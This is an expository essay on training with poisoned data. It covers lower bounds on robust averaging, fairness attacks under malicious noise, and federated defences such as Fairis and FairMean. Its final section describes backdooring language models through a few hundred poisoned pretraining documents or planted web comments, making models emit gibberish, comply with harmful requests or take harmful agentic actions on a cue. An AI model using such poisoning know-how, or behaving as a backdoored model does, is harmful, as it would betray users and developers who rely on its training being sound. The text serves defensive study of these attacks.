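1. The most accurate models are very large and memorise data from huge numbers of users, some of them fake.
2. Honest users differ widely. Asked to complete a sentence about the greatest tennis player of all time, they will give different names.
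3. Training repeatedly averages the users' gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers showing how a change in each of the model's parameters would affect its error on a user's data. Secure training therefore requires a secure way to estimate an average.
4. No method can estimate the honest average accurately when the gradients differ a lot, and the differences grow with the number of parameters.

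If f of N users are fake and each user sends a vector of length at most Δ, no method can guarantee an error below fΔ/(N − f) in estimating the honest users' average, because the same reports can be consistent with two different honest averages. For example, suppose 1,000 users each report a number between −1 and 1, and 100 of them are fake. Nine hundred report −1 and 100 report 1. If the fakes are the 100 who reported 1, the honest average is −1. If they are among the 900 who reported −1, the honest average is about −0.78. The reports are identical in both cases, so any estimate is off by at least 0.11 in one of them.

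El-Mhamdi and colleagues expect Δ to grow like √d, where d is now the number of parameters. For a model with 10¹² parameters, Δ is then a million. If one user in 1,000 is malicious, the estimated average may be wrong by a distance of about 1,000 (a squared error of a million). This is 0.1% of the length of the largest possible vector, the same proportion as for a single number. An error of this size does serious damage if the honest vectors mostly cancel out, because their true average may then have a length of 1,000 or less.

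### From averages to trained models

This argument is weakest in its step from averaging to training. In one textbook problem, the best model is the average of the users' vectors, so an algorithm that could securely solve every learning problem would have to estimate averages securely. But this does not show that any particular problem, such as training a language model, is equally hard. Errors in the parameters can also overstate the damage, because two large models with quite different parameters may give nearly the same answers.

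Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, have a result about training itself. It covers gradient-based training when the slope of the loss is steep wherever the loss is far from its minimum. If f of n users have fully poisoned data, the unavoidable excess loss is of order

(f/n) · ζ²/μ,

where ζ² bounds the average squared distance between an honest user's gradient and the honest average, and μ measures the steepness. The number of parameters does not appear, though it may affect ζ. If the honest users all have the same gradient, ζ is 0 and this error vanishes. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also accept that training can be secure when most users are honest and supply plenty of data from one shared distribution, but they consider this unrealistic for language. The hard case in the 2024 proof is again an averaging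 problem, so it limits what a method can promise for the whole class of models and does not predict the loss of each one.

The same work compares fake users with bad records scattered among everyone's data. If a share b/m of each user's records is poisoned, the excess loss is of order (b/m)·σ²/μ, where σ² measures the variation within one user's data. This formula does not depend on differences between users, so when users differ a lot, 1% of accounts with entirely false data can do more harm than 1% false records in every account.

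The unavoidable error may also depend on whether an attacker can send any gradient or only submit records. For a class of personalised learning systems, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) that poisoned data can reproduce the effect of every gradient attack. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) extends the method to a neural network and makes the network useless. But *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) proves that arbitrary gradients can harm performance on new cases more than poisoned data can. A limit that assumes arbitrary gradients may thus exaggerate the harm that false reviews can do.

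### Errors that do not grow with the number of parameters

The bound of El-Mhamdi and colleagues grows with the size of the model because it allows honest users' vectors to differ by their full length along a single direction. Much of robust statistics instead assumes bounded covariance, meaning that the variance of the honest data is at most σ² in every direction. Under this assumption, if a share ε of the data is poisoned, the best achievable error is of order σ√ε in any number of dimensions, according to a survey by Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*.

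This limit comes from two worlds as well. With σ = 1, suppose 1% of the data lies at a distance of 10 from the rest. Those records could be genuine, because they add only about 1 to the variance, or they could all be fake. The honest average differs by 0.1 between the two cases. Gupta, Hopkins and Price (2023), in *Beyond Catoni*, found the exact limit with unlimited data, apart from a small correction when ε is small:

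σ · √(2ε) · √(2d/(d + 1)).

The last factor is 1 in one dimension and never exceeds √2. With σ = 1 and ε = 0.001, the error is 0.045 in one dimension and 0.063 in 10¹² dimensions, where the other bound gave 1,000.

Both results are correct. When the variance is 1 in each of 10¹² directions, an honest vector still typically lies about a million from the average, but its differences from the others are spread over all the directions. In the worst case for El-Mhamdi and colleagues, one honest user in 1,000 differs from everybody else by two million in a single direction, which makes the standard deviation in that direction about 63,000.

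The error also depends on the estimator. Taking the median of each coordinate separately leaves a small error in each one, and these can add up to order ε√d even for Gaussian data. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data, can do as badly. Better algorithms rely on the fact that an attacker who controls a small share of the data must place it far away to move the average much. To shift the average by 1 with 0.1% of the data, the attacker must place those records about 1,000 away, which adds about 1,000 to the variance in that direction. The algorithm can look for directions with too much variance and discard or down-weight the records responsible.

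Diakonikolas, Li and colleagues tested such methods on artificial and real data in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017) and found that they worked well. The link between averaging and training also helps the defender, since researchers have used these methods to train models. *High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (2018) notes that this works for a wide range of convex problems, where training can't get stuck in a false minimum.

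Large models need more data. With σ = 1, *Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics (2019)* gives an error of order √ε + √(d/n) for n records. With d = 10¹² parameters and n = 10⁹ users, the second term is about 32, far larger than the first, but it is ordinary sampling error that would be there even without an attacker.

Bounded covariance is a questionable assumption for users' data. Speakers of a rare language may all differ from other users in the same direction, which makes σ large, and an algorithm designed for a small σ may discard their data as poison. Judging which bound applies to a model therefore requires measuring how much its honest users' data varies in its most variable direction, not just counting the model's parameters.

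### Model size and two common defences

Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, proves a direct link between size and vulnerability for linear and logistic regression. The theorem covers training that combines gradients with the geometric median or with a clipped mean, which shortens long gradients before averaging them. With H honest records, P poisoned ones and D parameters, it applies when

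D ≥ 169 · H²/P².

If the honest records' features point in random directions, the attacker can choose almost any outcome. For any model he wants, there is very probably a set of P records that makes training stop if it reaches that model.

If training uses the geometric median of the gradients, the attacker supplies P records that his chosen model fits perfectly, so their gradients at that model are zero. Each of the H honest gradients pulls the median away from zero with a force of 1 in its own direction. In D dimensions, when D is large, these directions are nearly at right angles, and the total pull is at most about 13H/√D, instead of the H it would be if they all pointed the same way. If this pull is less than P, the poisoned records hold the median at zero.

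With one poisoned record for every 100 honest ones, the condition holds for models with at least about 1.7 million parameters. The theorem as stated also requires at least 6,272·D·ln D honest records, where D is the number of parameters. That is about 150 billion records for a model with 1.7 million parameters, though Hoang describes a variant that relaxes this requirement. The theorem does not prove that training from an ordinary starting point would reach the attacker's model.

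The result may reflect these two defences more than learning in general. In linear regression with Gaussian features, if the current model is a distance r from the true one, the honest gradients have an average of length r and a standard deviation of at most √2·r in any direction. By Gupta and colleagues' formula, an optimal estimator with 1% poisoned data would be off by at most about 0.28r, so the estimated gradient would still point in roughly the right direction and training would not stop. Hoang leaves open whether the attack extends to all defences or to neural networks.

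Hoang's experiments tested two other defences, the coordinate-wise median and a trimmed mean that drops the most extreme values in each coordinate. On artificial data with 5,000 honest records, adding parameters first reduced the error and then increased it, until the model did worse than one that had learned nothing. Two poisoned records were enough to seriously harm linear regression with the trimmed mean. The best model size fell as the number of poisoned records rose, so hiding some of the features from the model can help. Image classifiers showed a similar pattern with at most 1% poisoned data.

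These experiments inserted false gradients directly into training instead of submitting false records. The difference does not matter in plain linear regression, where one record with freely chosen features can produce any gradient. But it would matter on a site that accepts only ratings from one to five, because an attacker could not submit such extreme records.

### What a lower bound means for one system

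A typical lower bound has the form "for every method, there exist a population and an attack that cause at least this much error". A mail service has only one population, which may be easier than the worst one. If invoices from unknown senders made up 30% of honest messages instead of one in nine, 1,000 examples would include 270 true labels for them and 100 false ones, and the majority would be right. If they made up 5%, the 100 false labels would outnumber the 45 true ones, but the filter would misclassify only 5% of honest messages.

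The bound rules out some promises. A vendor cannot truthfully guarantee an error of at most 2% on any kind of mail with 5% malicious noise, because the limit is 5.3% for a filter with fixed answers and 2.6% even for one that randomizes its answers. More data or a better algorithm would not help. The vendor would need an extra assumption, such as a supply of verified messages or known limits on how common each kind of message is. A buyer who sees a guarantee below the limit should look for that assumption and check whether it holds.

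El-Mhamdi and colleagues conclude that large models are "bound to be dangerous" and call for a moratorium on rushed deployment. Their theorems support only the narrower claim that no method can guarantee, for every possible set of honest users, that a few fake ones will hardly affect the average. How vulnerable a particular model is depends on its users and training method, and finding out requires taking measurements of that model and testing attacks on it.

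A low limit on unavoidable error doesn't show that a deployed system is safe, because that system may make far more errors than the best possible one. At a noise rate of 3%, the Kearns–Li limit is about 3.1%, but Koh and colleagues caused 24% error in a spam classifier with the same share of poisoned data.

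## Guaranteeing fairness when some of the data is dishonest

If 2% of a site's users belong to a minority, a system can get every one of their cases wrong and still have an overall error rate of only 2%. To protect the group, the site needs a guarantee about how the system treats that group. Poisoned data makes this harder to guarantee than overall accuracy.

### Two measures of unfairness

Suppose a freelancing site learns from past records which applicants to approve. Each record contains the applicant's details X, their group A (0 for the minority, 1 for the majority), and Y, which is 1 if the applicant deserved approval. The site approves an applicant if its rule h gives h(X) = 1.

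Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in both groups. The distance from it is

parity gap = |P(h(X) = 1 | A = 0) − P(h(X) = 1 | A = 1)|.

Equal opportunity compares only the applicants who merit approval:

opportunity gap = |P(h(X) = 1 | A = 0, Y = 1) − P(h(X) = 1 | A = 1, Y = 1)|.

If 50% of the majority and 30% of the minority deserve approval, a rule that makes no mistakes has an opportunity gap of 0 and a parity gap of 0.2. Closing the parity gap would require some wrong decisions. Parity may still be the better measure if the site doubts its records of who deserved approval, for example because past clients gave minority freelancers worse reviews for the same work.

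Both formulas refer to the population, but the site can calculate them only from its records. Suppose it has 10,000 records and an attacker controls 1% of them. The honest records cover 8,910 people from the majority and 990 from the minority. A rule approves half of the majority and 445 people from the minority, or 45%. The attacker's 100 records are invented minority applicants whom the rule approves. They raise the minority's measured approval rate to 545/1,090, or 50%, which matches the majority's, so the rule appears perfectly fair despite a real gap of five percentage points.

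If the minority is only 2% of people, there are 198 honest minority records, and the same 100 fakes can hide a gap of 25 points. The fakes would hardly change the majority's rate in either case. *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) finds a related problem when only the group labels are wrong, which is that enforcing a fairness condition directly on such data may introduce bias among the real people.

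### Four kinds of applicant

A cleverer learner can't fully solve this problem. Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, studied learners that must choose a rule from a fixed list. The noise is malicious, except that the attacker sees all the honest data before replacing any of it. Let η be the noise rate, P₀ the minority's share of the population and P₁ the majority's. For some lists, whatever the learner, there is a population and an attack for which, with probability at least one half,

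excess error ≥ min( η/(1 − η), 2P₀P₁ ) and

excess parity gap ≥ min( η/(2P₀P₁(1 − η)), 1 ).

"Excess" means compared with a better rule on the same list. With 1% corruption, the unavoidable excess parity gap, which more data does not reduce, depends on the size of the minority as follows.

| Minority's share of people | Excess parity gap |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.06 |
| 2% | 0.26 |
| 0.5% | 1 |

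The proof uses Kearns and Li's two-worlds argument, with four types of applicant. The table shows the argument for a 10% minority and 10,000 records, of which 9,900 are honest.

| Type | Honest records in world A | Honest records in world B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,860 majority, merit approval | The same |
| 2 | 940 minority, do not | The same |
| 3 | 50 minority, merit approval | 50 majority, do not |
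| 4 | 50 majority, do not | 50 minority, merit approval |

The list has two rules. Rule A approves types 1 and 3 and makes no mistakes in world A. Rule B approves types 1 and 4 and makes no mistakes in world B. In world A, the attacker uses his 100 records to add 50 type 3 applicants from the majority who do not merit approval and 50 type 4 applicants from the minority who do. In world B, he adds the reverse. Both datasets then contain 50 records of each kind for types 3 and 4, so the learner cannot tell the worlds apart.

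If the learner picks rule B in world A, it rejects the whole minority and approves the whole majority, a parity gap of 1. Rule A would have approved 50 of the 990 minority applicants and 99.4% of the majority, a gap of 0.94. The difference between these gaps is the 0.06 in the theorem. For a 2% minority, the better rule has a gap of 0.74 and the worse one still has a gap of 1. In these examples, both available rules are very unfair and the attacker can make the learner choose the worse one, so the theorem does not describe an attacker who turns a fair system into an unfair one.

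The result for equal opportunity is more troubling because the learner can pass over an available rule that makes no errors. If P₁₀ is the share of people who are in the minority and merit approval, the attacker can force an opportunity gap of η/(2P₁₀(1 − η)), provided there are enough suitable people to imitate. With 1% corruption and P₁₀ = 5%, the learner may choose a rule that rejects 10% of deserving minority applicants and no deserving majority applicants.

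These results depend on the fixed list. If the list included "reject everyone", the learner could choose that and be perfectly fair by both measures, whatever the data.

### Perfect accuracy scores and a biased rule

Konstantinov and Lampert prove that an attack on fairness need not reduce accuracy, so a site can't rely on a loss of accuracy to reveal one. They change the example so that everyone of types 3 and 4 merits approval. In world A, type 3 applicants belong to the minority and type 4 applicants to the majority, and in world B the reverse is true. Each rule now wrongly rejects 50 people, so both have an error rate of 0.5%, the lowest on the list. But one rejects 50 people from the majority, while the other rejects the only 50 minority applicants it could have approved.

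The attacker only has to lie about group membership. All his records have the correct answer for their type, so a check of the answers would find nothing wrong. Whichever rule the learner picks has optimal accuracy, and with probability at least one half it has the larger parity gap, by the same 0.06 or 0.26. Konstantinov and Lampert warn that such a bias could go unnoticed for a long time, especially if a system doesn't collect people's group when it makes decisions. *Adversarial Bias* (2025) reports the same pattern in experiments on four kinds of model, where poisoning made outcomes less equal without much reducing overall performance.

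There are also methods that do nearly as well as these limits allow. One keeps every rule whose measured error is close to the lowest on the list and whose measured gap is close to the smallest, then picks any rule that passes both tests. If a single rule is best on both counts in the population, then with enough data the chosen rule has an excess error of at most 6η and an excess parity gap of at most

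8η/(P₀/3 + η).

For small η, this upper bound and the lower bound both grow in proportion to η/P₀, so they match "up to constant factors", but the constants are large. With 1% corruption and a 10% minority, the formula gives 1.85, which guarantees nothing because no gap can exceed 1. With 0.1% corruption it gives 0.23, while the lower bound is 0.006. The method also requires η and P₀, which Konstantinov and Lampert suggest estimating by having a trusted authority verify a small random sample of the records.

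### What randomised rules change

Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, reached a more optimistic conclusion by letting the learner modify the rules on the list. For each group, the learner may follow a rule most of the time and otherwise approve applicants at random with some fixed probability. They prove that, under demographic parity, the learner's accuracy is then at most 2η/(1 − η) below that of the best fair rule on the list. At 1% corruption, this is about 2 percentage points. The loss is of the same order as the error that malicious noise makes unavoidable even without a fairness condition.

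Suppose a rule approves half of each group, and the attacker again adds 100 invented minority applicants whom the rule approves. The minority's measured approval rate rises to 595/1,090, or 54.6%, so the rule appears to favour the minority. The learner restores parity in the data by cancelling 8.4% of minority approvals at random. Only about 42 honest people lose their approval, 0.4% of all honest applicants, so accuracy falls only slightly. But all 42 belong to the minority, whose real approval rate falls to 45.8%, while the majority's stays at 50%.

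So the theorem bounds the loss of accuracy among real people, but the parity it provides holds only in the corrupted data. Konstantinov and Lampert measure the parity gap among real people. Both results are true, and they differ in three respects:

| | Konstantinov and Lampert | Blum and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Rules the learner may use | Only those on the list | Randomised versions, different for each group |
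| Assumption about the list | None for the lower bounds | At least one rule on it is exactly fair in the population |
| Where fairness must hold | In the population | In the corrupted data |

The wider choice of rules matters a great deal in the example with four types. A learner that could use an applicant's group would approve the minority members of types 3 and 4 and reject the majority members of those types, which is correct in both worlds. A site that does not know applicants' groups, or may not use them, cannot do this. The accuracy loss in the earlier theorem is only about η when η is small, although Blum and colleagues describe it as constant. The parity gap becomes large for small minorities.

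Requiring equal opportunity reduces accuracy more. Suppose the minority is 10% of people and half of each group deserves approval. Among 9,900 honest records, 495 minority applicants deserve approval and 495 do not, and the two types are easy to tell apart. The attacker adds 100 records of the second type, falsely marked as deserving approval. A perfect rule now appears to violate equal opportunity, because it approves all the deserving majority applicants but only 495 of the 595 minority applicants marked as deserving, or 83%.

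The learner can remove this apparent gap by approving the 495 undeserving minority applicants or by rejecting 17% of the deserving majority applicants, about 750 people. The first option causes fewer errors, but still gets 5% of cases wrong. A learner with no fairness condition would have made no errors, because the honest records of the second type outnumber the false ones by about five to one. In general, the unavoidable loss under the fairness condition is of order √η instead of η.

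The cost depends heavily on the fairness condition, as Blum and colleagues show for several others.

| Condition | What it requires | Worst-case loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Equal approval rates | Order η |
| Calibration | In each group, 60% of people with a predicted probability of 60% merit approval, and so on | Order η |
| Equal opportunity | Equal approval rates among the deserving | Order √η |
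| Equalised odds | Equal approval rates among the deserving and among the undeserving | Constant |
| Predictive parity | The same share of approved people are deserving | Constant |

The constant losses arise when a group is no larger than the attacker's budget. The attacker can then copy every record in the group with the opposite answer, so no rule can separate its deserving members from the others. Equalised odds requires the rule to do equally badly on everyone else, so half of all decisions may be wrong. A site that expects poisoning might therefore choose parity or calibration for small groups, but the table alone can't justify that choice. It shows how much accuracy is lost by satisfying each condition in the data, but not whether the condition holds among real people.

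### Minorities that look like attackers

A filter that deletes unusual records can also delete those of a sincere minority. Suppose 1,000 accounts rate an app on a scale from 0 to 10. 970 accounts give it 2, and 30 accounts from one town, all opened last month, give it 9. Those 30 may belong to members of a local association for blind people who signed up together and found that the app works well with a screen reader, or the developer may have opened them all. The ratings, dates and locations are the same in both cases.

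A filter that deletes ratings more than five points from the median removes all 30. This is correct if the developer opened the accounts. Otherwise, it deletes every rating from a blind user, and blind users see a score of 2 for an app that suits them. If the site keeps the ratings and shows blind users a separate score, it serves the association well, but a dishonest developer could choose that score. No filter threshold is right in both cases. The site needs other evidence, such as confirmation from the association or a test of the app by someone who uses a screen reader.

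The problem is well known in federated learning, where many clients, such as phones, hospitals or banks, each train a model on their own data and a server combines their updates. One common defence discards updates that are far from the others. *Federated Learning for Generalization, Robustness, Fairness* (2023) points out that this defence assumes all honest clients have similar data. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) cites work showing that standard defences may filter out honest clients with rare data, particularly from minority groups.

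Methods that give minorities more weight can favour attackers instead. In federated learning, these methods often give more weight to clients with high losses, and *FedPCA* (2025) notes that clients with wrong labels have high losses too. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) also warns that increasing an under-represented group's influence can make that group easier to attack. If a site weights its records so that a 2% minority counts as much as the other 98%, each minority record has 49 times the weight of a majority record, so an attacker would do best to pose as a member of the minority.

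### Newcomers

Influence limits apply to every new account because any of them could belong to an attacker. In the earlier example of the Influence Limiter, an account needed seven correct ratings to gain full influence. Such a rule affects occasional users more than frequent ones. Suppose, for simplicity, that a site ignores each account's first seven ratings. It has 80 frequent users who rate 50 items a year and 20 occasional users who rate ten. In the first year, the frequent users lose 14% of their ratings and the occasional users lose 70%. The occasional users' share of the ratings that count falls from 4.8% to 1.7%.

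If one group has more newcomers or occasional users, it has less influence even when its members are just as accurate. This resembles a failure of equal opportunity, with influence in place of approval. Resnick and Sami's lower bound implies that a recommender cannot entirely remove the delay before users gain influence and still withstand many fake accounts. A site can choose who faces this delay, for example by giving people who verify their identity a larger starting allowance, but this helps only those able and willing to verify.

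The Influence Limiter at least keeps a separate record for each target user, so a person with unusual tastes can gain full influence over others who share them. A site that publishes a single score and gives more weight to raters who agree with the majority would permanently limit that person to low influence.

### Users, suppliers and voters

A recommender affects people in several roles, and being fair to people in one role can be unfair to people in another. Suppose a music service has 90 listeners who like only pop and 10 who like only folk. It has 50 pop artists and 50 folk artists, and shows each listener 10 songs, so it makes 1,000 recommendations in total.

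- **Fairness to users** could mean that both groups of listeners get equally good recommendations. The service gives everyone the music they like, which fills 900 places with pop and 100 with folk. A pop artist then gets 18 places on average and a folk artist two.
- **Fairness to suppliers** could mean equal exposure for the two groups of artists. Folk then fills 500 places, at least 400 of them on the lists of people who don't like it.
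- **Fairness to voters** could mean that every listener has an equal say in one public chart. If the ten songs with the most votes win, the chart may be all pop, and the folk listeners get nothing they like.

"Our recommendations are fair" could mean any of these. A supplier could also ask for equal opportunity instead of parity, so that songs listeners would enjoy equally get equal exposure. That requires estimating how much listeners would enjoy each song, and the estimates depend on the same ratings an attacker can falsify.

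Fake accounts can exploit each kind of fairness. If a service with 100 real artists gives every artist equal exposure, someone who registers 100 fictitious artists gets half of all the places. If the service tries to improve results for the listeners it serves worst, fake listeners can get priority by reporting that they hate everything.

Fairness to voters depends most directly on knowing who owns each account. Suppose 99 people have one account each and another person has 50. The rule "one account, one vote" treats all 149 accounts equally, but gives that person 34% of the votes instead of 1%. Under the same rule, four family members who share an account have only one vote between them. A site can check from its own records that every account has the same weight, but to claim that every person does, it has to know which accounts belong to whom. Limiting each account's influence also limits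 what 50 accounts can do together, but it doesn't show that they have one owner.

### Fairis and clients that report their own bias

Federated learning raises a similar question about what deserves equal weight. If several banks train a shared model, the server can count each bank equally or in proportion to its number of customers. Trivedi, Kaaniche and colleagues (2026), in *Fairis*, consider both options in a defence against clients that try to make the shared model unfair while keeping it accurate. Each client k measures the opportunity gap gₖ of its own model on its own data and reports it. The basic version gives the client's update the weight

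ωₖ = (s − gₖ) / Σⱼ(s − gⱼ),

where s is a number slightly above 1 that the designer chooses. With s = 1.01 and three banks whose gaps are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, the weights are 0.44, 0.44 and 0.11. A second version multiplies each s − gₖ by the client's number of records.

Trivedi and colleagues prove that a client's weight falls whenever its reported gap rises and the other clients' gaps stay the same, but never reaches zero. They also prove that no client with a positive gap can get the weight it would have had with a gap of zero. The server shortens any update longer than C to length C, so an attacker with weight ω can move the shared model by at most ωC in each round. Trivedi and colleagues checked the main results in the proof assistant Lean.

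These results concern only the attacker's weight and do not guarantee that the resulting model is fair. The proofs also assume that malicious clients are a minority and, more importantly, that they report their gaps honestly. An attacker willing to sabotage the model would probably also lie about its gap. Trivedi and colleagues call the honesty assumption their sharpest limitation, and note that authenticating the sender of a score does not show that the score is correct.

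Even when every bank reports honestly, their separate reports can hide unfairness across the banks as a whole. Suppose one bank has 99 deserving applicants from group A and one from group B, and the model approves them all. Another bank has one from group A and 99 from group B, and the model rejects them all. Both banks correctly report a gap of 0 between the groups' approval rates. Across the two banks, the model approves 99% of deserving applicants from group A and 1% from group B.

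The experiments used three clients, one of them malicious. With equal weights, the attacker would have a third of the total.

| Data | Strength of attack | Attacker's weight | Change in attacker's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan credit-card records | 0.5 | 0.198 | 0.5 points |
| Taiwan credit-card records | 1 | 0.152 | 3.8 points |
| US census incomes (Adult) | 0.5 | 0.335 | 18.3 points |
| US census incomes (Adult) | 1 | 0.336 | 23.8 points |
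| US census incomes (Adult) | 2 | 0.183 | 20.1 points |

On the Taiwan data, Fairis cut the weight of a hard-to-detect attacker by 41% to 54%. On the census data, it made no useful difference at strengths up to 1, because the honest clients' models were so unfair that the attacker didn't stand out. The attacker's lower weight on the Taiwan data did not make the honest clients' models fair. In tests with the strongest attack, their opportunity gaps stayed between 0.41 and 0.54 under every method.

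An earlier method, FairFed, compares each client's gap with the average, so it can adapt to a population that is already unfair. But an attacker can keep its weight by matching the average. Trivedi and colleagues leave open how to keep this adaptability without letting attackers exploit it. They did not test Fairis against FairTrade, which they consider the strongest published defence against this kind of attack.

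Fairis could also penalise honest clients with few minority customers. If a small bank's model happens to reject one of its two deserving minority applicants, the bank may report a gap of 0.5 and lose much of its weight.

### FairMean and a cap on extra attention

Zheng, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *FairMean*, use "fairness" in another sense: the model should be about equally accurate for all honest clients. Some clients have poisoned labels, and the method tries to help honest clients with high losses without giving the poisoned ones too much influence. It multiplies a client's gradient by

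a(z) = 1 + κz/(z + τ),

where z is the client's loss and κ and τ are positive numbers that the designer chooses. The multiplier rises with the loss but never exceeds 1 + κ. With κ = τ = 1, a client with a loss of 0.25 gets 1.2 and a client with a loss of 9 gets 1.9. If the weights were proportional to the losses, the second client would get 36 times as much as the first.

One theorem shows that, without an attack, the best model by FairMean's measure has losses at least as evenly spread as the model with the lowest average loss, for a particular measure of spread. The other theorem concerns whether training converges when some labels are poisoned. It bounds the average squared slope of FairMean's objective for the honest clients by a term that shrinks as training continues, plus a term proportional to the square of the share of poisoned clients. Neither theorem guarantees that the model treats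 honest clients equally well during an attack.

The evidence for that comes from experiments. In one, ten clients trained a model to classify photographs, and two of the clients had photographs with randomly chosen wrong labels.

| Method | Average accuracy | Accuracy for the worst-served honest client |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary averaging | 60.6% | 37.6% |
| q-FFL, which favours high losses without a cap | 60.6% | 46.3% |
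| q-FFL with a trimmed mean | 32.7% | 0.5% |
| H-nobs, which screens out large updates | 63.4% | 50.8% |
| FairMean | 61.5% | 52.0% |

Adding a trimmed mean to q-FFL gave far worse results than using no defence. The clients' data differed a lot, so dropping extreme values probably removed much of what honest clients with unusual data contributed. FairMean also had the best result for the worst-served client in the other three tests with poisoned labels, although H-nobs had higher average accuracy in this test.

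Zheng and colleagues assume that poisoned clients have false labels but otherwise follow the protocol. This assumption matters because each client calculates its own multiplier and applies it before sending its gradient. A client that ignored the protocol could multiply its gradient by 1,000 despite the cap.

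## Applying the definitions to language models and other systems

A guarantee for a rating site applies to another kind of system only if we can say what corresponds to the site's accounts, scores and honest outcome. The table gives one reasonable answer for each of five systems.

| System | Who supplies the data | Unit of budget | Baseline | Output to protect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model trained on web text | Anyone who can publish online | Documents | The model without the false documents | What the model writes, including in rare situations |
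| Chatbot trained on feedback | Paid labellers or ordinary users | People or accounts | The behaviour with the highest average benefit | The chatbot's behaviour towards everyone |
| Model that looks up documents | The documents' authors | Documents retrieved for one question | A correct answer | The answer to that question |
| Federated learning | Phones, hospitals or banks | Clients | The model from honest clients' data | The shared model or each client's own version |
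| Spam filter | Senders, and recipients who report messages | Messages or accounts | What staff would decide after reading the message | The decision on each message |

### Backdoors from 250 documents

Developers pretrain a language model on an enormous collection of web text, then post-train it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Earlier studies of poisoned pretraining usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned documents or on their number. Their study, by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, was the largest of its kind at the time.

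They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They normally used about 20 tokens (words or fragments of words) per parameter, a standard estimate of the most efficient amount. The largest model was therefore trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text at random. These documents trained the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. To separate the effect of more data from that of a larger model, they also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text. They trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

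Gibberish has a very high perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is, so the attack's success could be measured. A perplexity increase of 50 from the trigger means the text is noticeably worse. With 250 or 500 documents, the increase at the end of training was above 200 for every model size. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the usual training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest.

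The same pattern held in fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on a smaller dataset. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made an 8-billion-parameter model comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

### Why a share of the data misleads

Suppose a developer tests whether poisoning 0.0005% of the training tokens is dangerous, starting with the 600-million-parameter model. That share is about 36 documents of the size used in the study, far fewer than the 100 that failed, so the developer will probably find no backdoor. In the training data of the 13-billion-parameter model, the same share is about 770 documents, more than the 500 that worked. A threat model that states a fixed share therefore describes a much stronger attacker when the model is larger, and finding no backdoor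 in a small model doesn't show that the same share is safe for a larger one.

A bound on average error can hold even when the model has the backdoor. The trigger almost never appears in honest text, so a model that writes gibberish after it can have nearly the same average loss as a clean model. The averaging bound of El-Mhamdi and colleagues doesn't explain the result, because that bound falls as the model gets larger if the number of fake users is fixed and the data grows in proportion to the model.

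Partition voting counts records, which is the right unit, but it would require much smaller models. To certify a next word against 250 inserted documents, a developer would need at least 501 models that all predicted that word. Splitting the largest model's 260 billion tokens into 501 parts leaves 519 million tokens each, enough for a model with about 26 million parameters by the same rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The developer would replace a 13-billion-parameter model with 501 models, each far smaller than the smallest one in the study.

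The number 250 is not a safety limit, because the failure with 100 documents concerns one attack and a better one might need fewer. It also does not apply to every kind of attack. Anthropic describes the finding as applying to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Souly and colleagues did not test models above 13 billion parameters. Such backdoors did not survive post-training in a limited test they ran, but they left open whether the backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

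### From a web page to a finished model

The study assumed that the 250 documents were already in the training data. An attacker who posts text online can't be sure that it will get there. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance for comments on ordinary web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from a large public web archive. They then replaced real comments in stored copies of pages and ran the copies through the software that turns web pages into training data. The inserted text survived extraction in 71.9% of cases, and 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the later filters. The overall chance is

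0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to place 250 documents. A budget counted in attempts is easier to relate to an attacker's time and money than one counted in documents that have already passed the filters. The estimate could be too high or too low. It counts pages without comment sections as failed attempts, although an attacker could skip them. But the researchers posted nothing on live sites, which may block automated comments, and they tested only one publicly documented set of filters.

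Graf and colleagues also trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that favoured one company over a competitor. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. Clean post-training removed more of this effect in the largest model, where the difference fell to 2.6 points, than in the smallest (65 million parameters), where it fell from 18.6 points to 7.4.

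Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found the opposite trend for a different behaviour. They planted a backdoor during pretraining that would make models take a harmful action when a certain cue appeared, then trained the models to operate a computer. All the models were pretrained on the same amount of text, including about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the tokens. After clean post-training, each model had 32 attempts at every prompt. The share of prompts with at least one harmful action was 13% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 52% for 1.7 billion and 93% for 4 billion.

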